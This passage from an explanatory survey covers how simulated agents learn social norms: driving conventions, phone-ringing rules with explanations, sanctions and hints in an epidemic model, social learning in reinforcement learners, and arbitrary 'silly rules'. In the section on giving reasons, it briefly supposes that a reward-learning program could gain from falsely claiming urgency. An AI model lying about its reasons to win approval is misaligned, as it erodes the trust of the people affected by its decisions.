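Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 drivers on a grid and considered a norm established once the average payoff reached 3.5, since it could not reach 4 while drivers sometimes chose a side at random. The population settled on the left in about half of the runs and on the right in the others. It settled fastest when each driver met only its four nearest neighbours. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that small neighbourhoods might form rival local customs and delay agreement. Adding one driver who always kept right did not change how fast the population settled, but adding four did.

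How quickly the drivers agreed on a side depended heavily on how they learned. A follow-up paper, *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008), compared several learning methods. Drivers that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, agreed after about 100 rounds. Drivers that counted their partners' past choices and played the best reply to them took about 50,000 rounds.

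In these papers, "social learning" means learning from games with many different partners instead of one fixed opponent. The drivers never watch others play, so in Bandura's terms they learn from direct experience. A newcomer who learned this way would have to find out which side to drive on by having collisions. The papers call the result a norm, but strictly speaking it is a convention, because nobody punishes a driver for choosing the wrong side.

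In the model, a driver distinguishes only whether the other car is on its left or its right. In *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2022) object that the correct action often depends on more than that. In their example, a self-driving car waits to turn left at a British T-junction while another car approaches on the main road. Whether it should go or yield depends on its role, the distance between the cars and their speeds. The rewards also vary by degree, because two drivers can avoid a crash without making the best pair of choices.

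### When should a phone ring?

Researchers have studied situation-dependent rules most thoroughly with a simulated phone. A program has to decide whether its owner's phone rings or stays silent in 40 situations, which combine the owner's location (home, a party, a meeting, a library or an emergency room), the caller (a relative, a friend, a colleague or a stranger) and the type of call (casual or urgent).

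The decision affects the owner, the caller and the people nearby, whom the researchers call neighbours. Each gets a payoff. For a call from a friend during a meeting, with one neighbour present, the payoffs are as follows:

| Call and response | Owner | Caller | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, phone rings | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Casual, phone silent | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Urgent, phone rings | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
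| Urgent, phone silent | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the program gives everyone's payoff equal weight, the best rule is to keep the phone silent in meetings unless the call is urgent. This rule has the same form as the London office's rule about Friday afternoons. The program does not know the table, so it has to learn the rule from what happens after each call.

The agent could learn the best action for each of the 40 situations separately, but then it would learn nothing about an urgent call in a meeting from an urgent call in a library. Rules let it generalise, since a rule such as "if the call is urgent, ring" covers 20 situations at once. The hard part is finding out which features to include in a rule.

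### Evolving if-then rules

Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, had each program evolve its own set of rules. Every rule has a condition, an action, a predicted reward and a measure of how accurate that prediction has been. The program starts with no rules, and handles each call in this way:

1. It collects the stored rules whose conditions fit the call. If these recommend too few of the possible actions, it makes up new ones by taking some features of the current situation as the condition and picking an action at random.
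2. It estimates the value of ringing and of staying silent by averaging the predictions of the rules for each, with more weight on the fitter rules. It usually picks the better action but sometimes tries a random one.
3. It combines the payoffs and sanctions that follow into one reward, *r*, and updates the rules that recommended the chosen action. Each prediction *p* moves a tenth of the way towards the reward: *p* ← *p* + 0.1(*r* − *p*).
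4. It merges rules where it can. "If the call is urgent and from a friend, ring" may give way to "if the call is urgent, ring" when the general rule predicts rewards more accurately.
5. Once the rules have enough experience behind them, it breeds new ones. It draws 30% of the rules that recommended the action, takes the two fittest as parents, and swaps parts of their conditions to make two children. It may also add a condition to a child or remove one.
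6. If it has more than 30 rules, it deletes some, preferably unfit ones.

For example, when the rule "if the call is urgent, ring" predicts a reward of 0.5 and ringing for an urgent call earns 1, the prediction rises to 0.55.

A rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts rewards, so a rule that predicts a low reward can be just as fit as one that predicts a high one. In the meeting, the rule "always ring" earns 0 for a friend's casual call and 1 for an urgent one, so any single prediction will often be wrong. Separate rules for casual and urgent calls can both be accurate. Above a small threshold, doubling a rule's error divides its accuracy score by 32. Inaccurate general rules therefore tend to be replaced by specific ones, which is how the program discovers that a feature matters. The merging in step 4 removes conditions that make no difference.

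If rewards depend on a feature that the program does not record, such as whether the meeting has started, the program may wrongly attribute that feature's effect to a rule, which is a form of confounding.

### Giving a reason for an exception

People who hear a phone ring in a meeting can't tell a violation from a justified exception, because they don't know how urgent the call is. If they frown at every ringing phone, the owner's program gets the same negative feedback for a call from a hospital as for one from a salesman, and it may learn to ignore both.

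*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tested a remedy in which each program shares the situation behind its decision. When a phone rings, its owner's program tells the people nearby who is calling and whether the call is urgent. When the phone stays silent, the program can tell the caller where the owner is. The other people's programs work out what they would have done in that situation, and sanction the owner only if they would have acted differently.

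The simulation compared three kinds of program, in populations of 250 or 1,000. The first kept to fixed norms, such as "answer family" and "ignore calls in meetings", and tossed a coin when two of them conflicted. The second also learned from past sanctions. The third learned from sanctions and revealed its context. Ajmeri and colleagues measured social experience, which combines the payoffs of everyone affected, and cohesion, the share of affected agents who saw an action as complying with the norms. When the programs weighed everyone's payoffs equally, the results were:

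| Program | Social experience | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norms | 0.53 to 0.56 | about 52% |
| Learning from sanctions | 1.11 to 1.22 | 61% to 64% |
| Learning from sanctions and revealing context | 2.14 to 2.19 | 82% to 83% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers set the payoffs. A neighbour who hears a phone ring in a meeting normally gets a payoff of −1, but this becomes +1 if the neighbour accepts the reason for the call, as though the interruption had been welcome. A colleague who accepts that a call was urgent has still been distracted from the discussion. The rise in cohesion is better evidence that revealing context helps, because cohesion is measured from neighbours' judgements rather than their payoffs.

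Revealing context also helped programs less when they gave the neighbours' payoffs much more weight than their owners'. These programs ignored calls they should have answered. Their average social experience was negative whether they revealed their context (−0.14) or not (−0.33).

Agrawal and colleagues had their programs give reasons in the form of rules. Suppose Alice is in a meeting and her program lets her phone ring for an urgent call from her sister. It sends the other programs the two rules behind its decision, "ring for urgent calls" and "ring for family". Of these, Charlie's program follows only the first, so it compares that rule with "ignore calls in meetings", using its own estimates of each rule's value. If ringing has the higher value, it accepts the explanation. Otherwise it sanctions Alice, and her program adjusts the value of its rules.

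The researchers ran this simulation eight times for 10,000 steps in each of four societies. Selfish agents cared only about their own payoff, considerate agents only about other people's, and pragmatic agents about everyone's equally. (Other researchers have built agents that also dislike unequal payoffs.) The mixed society was half pragmatic, with the rest split between the other two types. Each cell gives social experience, then cohesion:

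| Society | Fixed norms | Evolved rules, no explanations | Evolved rules with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 0.68 / 27% | 1.21 / 56% | 1.94 / 89% |
| Selfish | 0.68 / 27% | 1.10 / 49% | 1.55 / 68% |
| Considerate | 0.69 / 27% | 0.97 / 70% | 1.93 / 77% |
| Mixed | 0.67 / 27% | 1.12 / 58% | 1.76 / 78% |

Explanations improved both measures in every society, but the rules that agents learned are less encouraging. In the pragmatic society without explanations, at least 90% of agents came to follow several cautious rules, such as ringing for urgent calls, for people the owner knows, and in an emergency room. With explanations, the most general rule to pass 90% was "always ring", which ignores the situation even though these agents had a way to discuss it.

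The payoffs explain how this could happen. As in the earlier study, a neighbour who accepts an explanation gains from the ringing, and a neighbour who expected a phone to ring loses if it stays silent. At first, ignoring a friend's casual call in a meeting was the better choice, with a payoff of 0.5 compared with 0 for answering. Once the neighbour expects phones to ring, the payoff is 2 for answering and −1.5 for ignoring, so "always ring" persists once enough agents have adopted it. High cohesion then means that nobody objects to the noise, but it is little evidence of whether the library is a good place to read.

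*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) predicts that norms in general persist through a similar bandwagon effect, in which sanctions produce compliance and the habit of sanctioning reinforces itself. It also conjectures that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms by observing its sanctions. Under this theory, norms do not depend on personal relationships or on what one individual knows. In the phone example, "ring for family" could be a norm because it applies to everybody's family, but "ring for Alice's sister" could not.

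Agrawal and colleagues also compared their programs with the earlier ones that revealed everything. After 3,000 steps, cohesion was about 74% for both. The rule-based programs decided about 50 times faster, because they did not have to search a growing history of past calls, and they kept about a fifth of the context private. A person can also read their rules and spot one like "always ring", whereas the earlier programs predicted payoffs by linear regression and had no explicit rules.

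Giving a reason can reveal too much, since an owner may not want a whole meeting to know that the hospital is calling. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) describes agents that consider people's values and give only the information needed to justify a decision. In simulations, these agents produced a better social experience than agents that shared more. An agent may also lie about its reasons. Ajmeri and colleagues mention a father who says that his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation, but they leave the effect of such white lies on norms to future work. Every reason in their simulation was true. If a false claim of urgency worked just as well, a program that learned from rewards would have an incentive to make it, and the neighbours would eventually have to stop believing such claims.

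### Sanctions, messages and hints

People often express disapproval without punishing anyone. In *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021), agents queue for food at a shop, and those who see someone jump the queue respond with anger or disdain. The queue-jumper may also feel shame or guilt. Agents that took these emotions into account followed the queueing norm more often, and their society was better off.

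Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, went on to compare several kinds of reaction in a simulated epidemic. A hundred agents, 30 of them infected at the start, move between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm is that agents with symptoms must stay out of public places. An agent that breaks it may meet with one of the following:

- **A sanction.** Others force it into quarantine at home.
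- **A message.** Someone tells it that going to the café with these symptoms can lead to quarantine.
- **An expressed emotion.** Someone shows disapproval, which is unpleasant in itself.
- **A hint.** Someone is cold towards it, which is unpleasant and also suggests that a sanction may follow.

A message is especially useful for learning a rule that depends on the situation, because it includes both the condition and the consequence. The agent does not have to work out whether the café, the cough or the time of day caused offence. Everyone in the same place can also see these reactions, so bystanders learn from what happens to others, unlike the drivers in Sen and Airiau's model.

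The agents learned by Q-learning. They treated a message as a possible future sanction and gave it half the weight of a real one. A hint counted for 30% as a forecast, on top of its immediate emotional effect. To make the comparison fairer, Tzeng and colleagues gave every society except the one with no reactions the same total amount of communication. The society that relied on sanctions alone used them 38% of the time. The others used sanctions 20% of the time and a softer reaction 18% of the time. The results, averaged over 20 runs, were as follows:

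| Reactions | Healthy | Died | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stayed home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
| Sanctions only | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Sanctions and messages | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Sanctions and emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Sanctions and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

Hints did best by a wide margin. As the researchers modelled it, a hint combines a sanction with a message, so an agent that received one got both an immediate penalty and a forecast. That combination may explain the result better than subtlety does. The result does not show that gentle reactions work better than harsh ones, because replacing half of the sanctions with messages made almost no difference, and replacing them with emotions made things worse.

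Part of the hints' effect also seems to have been indirect. The hints concerned staying at home, but the societies with any kind of reaction differed by only four percentage points on that measure. They differed much more in vaccination, which no norm required. Vaccination cannot fully explain the outcomes either, since the society without reactions had a high vaccination rate and still lost 41% of its members.

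The simulated agents mistook one healthy agent in five for a sick one, so they could sanction someone who had done nothing wrong. But they never misunderstood a reaction, and every reaction was sincere. A real newcomer may misread a reaction, or the reaction may be insincere. Tzeng and colleagues point out that a woman who notices a man's coldness in a café may be wrong to think it is directed at her.

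### Learning from people's choices

Researchers set all the payoffs in these simulations, deciding, for example, how much a ringing phone bothers people in a library. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that accurate values are hard to get from real users. A program could instead start from choices that people have made. This is particularly useful for privacy, because people differ in what they are willing to reveal. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest giving a new program crowdsourced data about different kinds of users, so that it does not have to learn its owner's preferences from scratch.

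One way to use such data is collaborative filtering, the technique by which online shops recommend products that similar customers bought. Suppose Marta has told her program how to handle three kinds of disclosure, such as whether colleagues may know that a relative is calling. The program now has to decide whether they may know that a call is from a hospital. It compares her three answers with those of other users. Tom gave the same answer in all three cases, Lee in two and Priya in one. Tom and Lee would keep the hospital's call private, and Priya would reveal it. If each person's vote counts in proportion to their agreement with Marta, the support for revealing it is

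(1/3) / (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/6

so the program keeps the call private. A real system would use many more people and questions, but the principle is the same.

This method needs no payoffs or sanctions, and it can predict choices in cases the owner has never considered. It does not work for a situation nobody has answered questions about, or for an owner who has not answered any. It also predicts what Marta would choose, which may differ from what her colleagues would accept. Under pluralistic ignorance, the staff's own preferences would differ from the norm, so to learn the norm, a program would also have to ask people what they think their colleagues approve of.

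In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) ran initial experiments on how people represent norms and found that the norms were closely tied to particular contexts. They then proposed an algorithm that learns norms from such data while tracking each norm's context and how uncertain the evidence is.

A program can also learn from people's behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted this method to conflicting norms in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*. In their model, each norm has its own reward function, and an expert decides which norms take priority. For the phone, that would mean observing an expert who silences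 casual calls in meetings but takes urgent ones, and inferring that urgent calls take priority over keeping quiet. Like imitation learning, the method depends on someone choosing a suitable expert.

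## Can reinforcement learning produce agents that learn from others?

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from rewards and penalties. The drivers who settled on one side of the road learned this way, each using only the games it played itself. In the early 2020s, several groups of researchers put such learners into worlds where they could also watch skilled agents or see whom others punished. The researchers did not reward copying itself. They wanted to know whether the learners would begin to learn from others because it helped them get more reward. Standard learners mostly failed to do so until the researchers changed the learners or their training.

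### Ignoring an expert in plain view

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) uses Goal Cycle, a game on a 13 by 13 grid with three identical goal tiles. An agent gets 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each further tile it visits in the right order, but loses 1.5 for each tile it visits out of order. The agent isn't shown the order and has to work it out in each round. From any tile, only one of the other two is the correct next tile, so a random guess earns ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. An untrained agent therefore loses points on average when it explores, and it soon learns to stop at the first tile.

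Experts move around the same grid as the learner, collecting their own rewards, and have no incentive to teach. An agent's colour changes from red to blue as it earns points and goes back to red when it makes a mistake, so the learner can see the outcomes of other agents' actions as well as the actions.

Standard reinforcement learning makes little use of this information. To explain why, Ndousse and colleagues describe a simpler game in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and only the goal brings a reward. One common training method adjusts the agent's parameters θ in the direction

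∇J(θ) = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took at time *t*, and Rₜ is the reward that followed. The formula makes an action more likely in proportion to that reward. As long as the learner never reaches the goal, every Rₜ is zero, so the whole sum is zero. An expert could open the door in front of the learner in every round without changing the learner at all. Q-learning runs into a similar problem. It comes to estimate that every action is worth nothing, and seeing an open door does not contradict that estimate.

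Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the learner a second task, predicting what it would see next from its current view and action. If an expert unexpectedly opens a door, the prediction is wrong, and the error changes the learner's neural network even when no reward arrives. To predict well, the learner also has to anticipate what the expert will do, although nobody tells it which part of the image is an expert. The extra task does not reward copying, so the learner can still learn to stop following another agent if following it leads to penalties.

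The researchers trained each type of agent five times. All the agents that trained alone stopped after one tile, even with the prediction task, and so did all those that trained among experts without the task. Most agents that had both the experts and the prediction task ended up scoring higher than the experts, though some runs failed completely. A simpler task, reproducing the current image instead of predicting the next one, also helped, but less.

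The successful learners beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried out the tiles and incurred the penalties, then following it once it had found the right order. Less skilled experts were less useful. Learners that trained with them still did better than agents that trained alone, but only one run in five overtook its experts.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the social learners into three new environments without further training. One had four goal tiles, which allow six possible orders instead of two. In the other two, a set of four rooms and a maze, walls hid a single goal. Each environment had new experts that knew it well. The researchers also tested agents trained by imitation learning on the original experts' exact observations and actions. These imitators did worse than the original experts in all three environments. The social learners outperformed the original experts in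 the four-tile environment and the maze, where those experts did badly. The social learners had learned to follow an expert who knew the way, rather than a particular route as the imitators had.

After about 500,000 rounds among experts, however, one agent that Ndousse and colleagues examined had become so dependent on them that it stopped exploring when it was alone. When they switched its training to 75% solo rounds and 25% rounds with experts, it could both learn from experts and explore alone. It did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, because they had never discovered the strategy of visiting the tiles in order.

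The game was also built to favour learning from others. When exploring carried no penalty, agents did not come to rely on experts. All the agents had to reach the same tiles in the same order, and their colour showed how well they were doing. In the London office, Marta wants her budget approved and Lee wants the web shop back online, and no colour shows how well either is doing. Ndousse and colleagues leave to future research the cases where experts have different goals or the learner cannot see who is succeeding.

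### Remembering after the demonstrator has gone

The agents in Goal Cycle followed experts who were still present, but a newcomer often has to apply later what a colleague showed it once. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents at Google DeepMind to do this. They define "cultural transmission" as the ability to acquire a behaviour from another agent in real time and retain it.

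Their game, GoalCycle3D, sets the same kind of task in a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumps and obstacles. The agent visits coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining 1 point for a correct sphere and losing 1 for a wrong one. The reverse order is also correct, so with *n* spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

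To measure transmission, the researchers compared an agent's score in three situations. A_full is its score when an expert is present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score without an expert. With *E* as the expert's own score, the measure is

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/*E* + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/*E*

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent would score 0 alone. If the agent follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves, it scores 20 when the expert stays throughout and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so its CT is ½ + ¼ = 0.75. If it remembers, it scores 20 both times and its CT is 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of 0.

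In a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent went through four phases of training. It first learned to move around, without scoring much. Then it learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the order of the spheres after the expert had gone, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experimenting on its own. By then it was slightly more efficient than the expert, which was scripted to go to the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough. A low CT can therefore mean either that an agent cannot learn from others or that it no longer needs to.

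Agents that had only memory and their own rewards learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Success required several additions:

- **A demonstrator that comes and goes.** Because the expert disappeared at random during training, remembering the order paid off.
- **Memory.** Without it, the agent scored nothing.
- **An attention task.** The agent had to predict the demonstrator's position. Without this task, it treated the demonstrator as background noise.
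- **Gradually harder worlds.** For complex landscapes, the training program made the tasks harder only while CT stayed high.

The resulting agent could remember a demonstration for much longer than its training required. It trained in rounds of 1,800 steps, but after watching a demonstration for 900 steps, it kept performing well for several more stretches of 900 steps. It also learned from a human player, although the researchers tested this with only one person, a member of their own team.

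Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from research on animals to check that the information came from the demonstrator. They showed the agent one of the two correct directions around the spheres and recorded which one it then used. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle went in the direction the agent had seen. Both directions earned the same reward, so only the demonstration could explain the choice.

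But when the demonstrator showed a wrong order, the agent followed that too, and kept repeating it after the demonstrator had left, even though each mistake lost it points. The agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had never needed to learn when not to follow one. In terms of the office records, it had learned to copy the action column without checking the outcomes. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mixture of good demonstrators, unreliable ones and ones with different goals, so that an agent learns when to follow and when to explore for itself.

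### Learning norms from public sanctions

These agents learned useful routes, but nobody objected when they went the wrong way. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied groups whose members could punish one another, with no norms set in advance. Each agent could "zap" others nearby with a beam. One hit froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for 25 steps.

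An agent in this system learns in four stages, which run at the same time:

1. **It receives a public log of sanctions.** Whenever one agent has another within range, the log stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent gets the whole log, including events it did not witness.
2. **It trains a classifier.** This is a neural network that takes the image from just before the decision and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. Each agent has its own.
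3. **It gets a motive to punish with the group.** The agent receives a bonus if it zaps someone whom its classifier gives at least a 50% chance of being punished. If it zaps anyone else, it pays a penalty, which was twice as large as the bonus in the main experiments. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
4. **It learns how to act.** Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards from the game and these internal bonuses. Nothing pays the agent directly for complying, so it learns to comply only because others zap it when it doesn't.

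The classifier resembles the shared classification of Hadfield and Weingast, but the agents have to develop it from their own punishments rather than receive it from elders or courts. These punishments are almost random at first. For example, an agent may begin by zapping whoever is about to take its berry, and such accidental patterns can become norms as others learn to punish the same thing.

The experiments used two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green or blue berries and can replant bushes in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. The group therefore has to agree on a colour and stop members from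 leaving the planting to others. In the second game, a version of Clean Up, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution. An agent that eats apples while others clean does better than they do.

Groups with the classifier and the motive to punish earned more in both games than groups of standard learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, but the agents now aimed them at those who planted the wrong colour or did no work.

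Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If many agents happened to plant blue early on and punished idlers, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the habit became stable. Vinitsky and colleagues regard this as realistic, since human groups also get stuck with norms that suit nobody. But it also makes adding such an agent to an existing group risky, because the classifier learns what the group punishes whether or not the group should punish it.

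The researchers also had to stop each classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers could not establish the cause, but one possibility is that once everyone had stopped a bad behaviour, no examples of it remained, so the classifier unlearned the group's disapproval of it. The rule miner in the simulated park had the same problem. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but an office program with a frozen classifier would keep enforcing the customs of its first few months after the staff had changed them.

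Groups did better than standard learners even when each agent could learn only from sanctions it had observed itself, but not as well as with the full public log. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the log to gossip, or to a shared database in which self-driving cars might record which manoeuvres made other drivers honk. Agents in the games know which events are sanctions, but a self-driving car might not, because drivers also honk to warn of danger. The classifier also received only a single image. It could recognise free riders because eating turned an agent grey, but it could not learn a norm whose violation, such as breaking a promise, leaves no visible trace.

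### Why groups might enforce pointless rules

Like the preference for blue berries, many human norms have no obvious benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls such arbitrary norms "silly rules", though the people who follow them may take them very seriously.

One example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly might reasonably skip smoking the feathers. That would violate the norms of the Awá, who mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers.

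Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules let members of a group see whether it still enforces its rules in general. In their model, each interaction has a victim, a potential rule-breaker and a bystander, who may be a punisher, meaning someone who punishes violations. The potential rule-breaker complies if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the potential rule-breaker complies and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but everyone still finds out whether the bystander is a punisher. Staying in the group is worthwhile if more than half of its members are punishers, ignoring what members lose by signalling that they will punish.

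Members have to estimate the share of punishers in their group. If a member's past experience is equivalent to having met *α* punishers and *β* non-punishers, the estimate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). A member whose experience amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates 60%, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers that only to 59%. After a shock to confidence, the same experience might count for no more than 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The estimate is still 60%, but one more non-punisher now lowers it to 40%, and the member may leave a group that is worth staying in. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, the member gets ten observations for each one that can hurt, and is more likely to learn in time that the group is worth staying in.

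The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions concerned silly rules still existed 250 time steps after such a loss of confidence, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, which made belonging to the group harmful, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. The researchers count this as an advantage too, because the members were better off leaving.

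Silly rules helped only when punishers lost little by signaling in each interaction that they would punish. Suppose that 60% of members are punishers. The victim of an important interaction gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and since a member is the victim half of the time, each important interaction is worth 0.1 to it. If a punisher loses 0.02 per signal and there are ten interactions for each important one, it loses 0.2 for every 0.1 it gains and would do better to leave. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when punishers lost 0.02 per signal. These groups also did worse whenever members were already confident about the share of punishers, because the members then learned nothing new from the rules.

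Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a learning agent should try to tell silly rules from important ones, even if it follows both, and should give up the silly ones first when it cannot follow them all. When important rules differ between two groups, there is usually a reason, whereas silly rules can differ for no reason. They also suggest that if many machines ignored silly rules, people could find it harder to see whether their norms still hold, but they did not test this.

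### Punishing as a skill that needs practice

Agents in that model already know how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that start without this knowledge and finds a second way an arbitrary norm can help.

Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, but it takes effect only 100 steps later, when it reduces the value of each further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the loss. The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate one change colour. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo.

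An agent that hits a marked violator with its beam gains 15 points, and the violator loses 35, the value of almost nine berries. The group therefore loses 20 points. When an agent hits an innocent agent, the attacker loses 20 points and the victim loses 35, so the group loses 55.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with one taboo, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects did. They learned faster with two taboos. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared the total earnings of 15 populations under each set of rules. Populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more in periods four to six, and the difference in periods four and five remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. Later, they still avoided the poison better but no longer earned more overall.

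Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to the order in which the agents learned. An agent has no reason to avoid a taboo berry until others have learned to punish well, which involves noticing a marked agent, chasing it and aiming the beam. These skills are the same whichever berry the violator ate, so the harmless berry gave the agents more practice at punishing. But to comply, an agent must recognise each forbidden berry separately.

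To test this explanation, the researchers took agents out of the game at various stages and put them in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents from groups with two taboos punished the marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among groups with one taboo, those that punished more early in training also avoided the poison more later (a correlation of −0.86 between early punishment and later eating). Among groups with two, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant. The comparison between one-taboo and two-taboo groups is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the correlations within each.

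*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, varied the group size, the number of berry types and how long the poison took to act. The extra taboo tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. It also made punishment more reliable. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents after learning not to, while groups with both taboos did not.

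The experiment shows that even a useless rule's benefits can outweigh its drawbacks for a while, if the group is still learning to enforce its rules. A group that already enforces them well gains less from the practice but still bears the drawbacks. The experiment does not show that the second rule had to be useless. A taboo on a second poisonous berry might have given the same practice and also prevented harm, but the experiment did not include that condition.

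*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement that they then apply to new ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 arbitrary norms, because a model cannot have learned such norms from its training text.

### What the designers supplied

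How much of this behaviour emerged by itself depends on what the researchers had put in beforehand:

| Study | Added to the agent | Supplied by the game or training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndousse and colleagues | A task of predicting the next observation | Experts with the same goals, visible success, a penalty for exploring | When to wait and whom to follow |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | Memory and a task of predicting the demonstrator's position | Demonstrators that come and go, worlds of rising difficulty | To follow, to remember and, in a simple world, to experiment alone |
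| Vinitsky and colleagues | A classifier and a motive to punish in line with it | A public log of labelled sanctions, colours that reveal recent work | Which behaviour to punish, and a shared crop or cleaning task |
| Köster and colleagues | Nothing specific to norms | The taboos, visible marks on violators, a reward for punishing them | How to punish, and then how to comply |

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents developed the content of their norms, whereas Köster and colleagues fixed the content in advance to study enforcement separately. In both studies, the agents punished because the researchers rewarded it, through an internal bonus in one and points in the other. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, by contrast, punish to maintain one another's confidence that they will punish together. The experiments therefore show what can happen in a group whose members want to punish violators, but they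 don't explain where that motive comes from when no one has built in a reward for punishing, as with the colleague who wrote "On a Friday?"

These methods also need far more experience than the Bayesian newcomer in the orchard did. Köster and colleagues followed their agents over hundreds of millions of steps. A program in a real office would therefore have to acquire the general ability to learn from others elsewhere, then apply it quickly in the office. The agents trained by Ndousse and colleagues and by Bhoopchand and colleagues could do this for routes. In the experiments on norms, agents trained within their own groups and were not tested on whether they could move to another group and pick up different norms.

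## How well do language-model agents learn a community's unwritten rules?

A language model already knows many human customs, can read a complaint in plain English, and can state its guess about a norm. Researchers can therefore place it in an unfamiliar group and see what it works out within a few hundred steps, whereas a reinforcement learner would need millions. The first designs, from 2024, mostly relied on other agents to state the norm. In tests from 2026, the model isn't told the norm, and in one of these the best model finished its task without breaking the norm a little over half the time.

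### Two designs from 2024

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave each agent a database of norms written in words. Each entry has a norm, such as "no smoking indoors", a score for its importance, and a label for whether it describes what people do or what they ought to do. Agents pick up candidate norms from conversations and observations. An agent adopts a candidate only if it fits the conversation or observation it came from, is new, has the right label, and does not conflict with a norm the agent already holds. After that, the agent's prompts include the norm whenever it plans its day or chooses an action.

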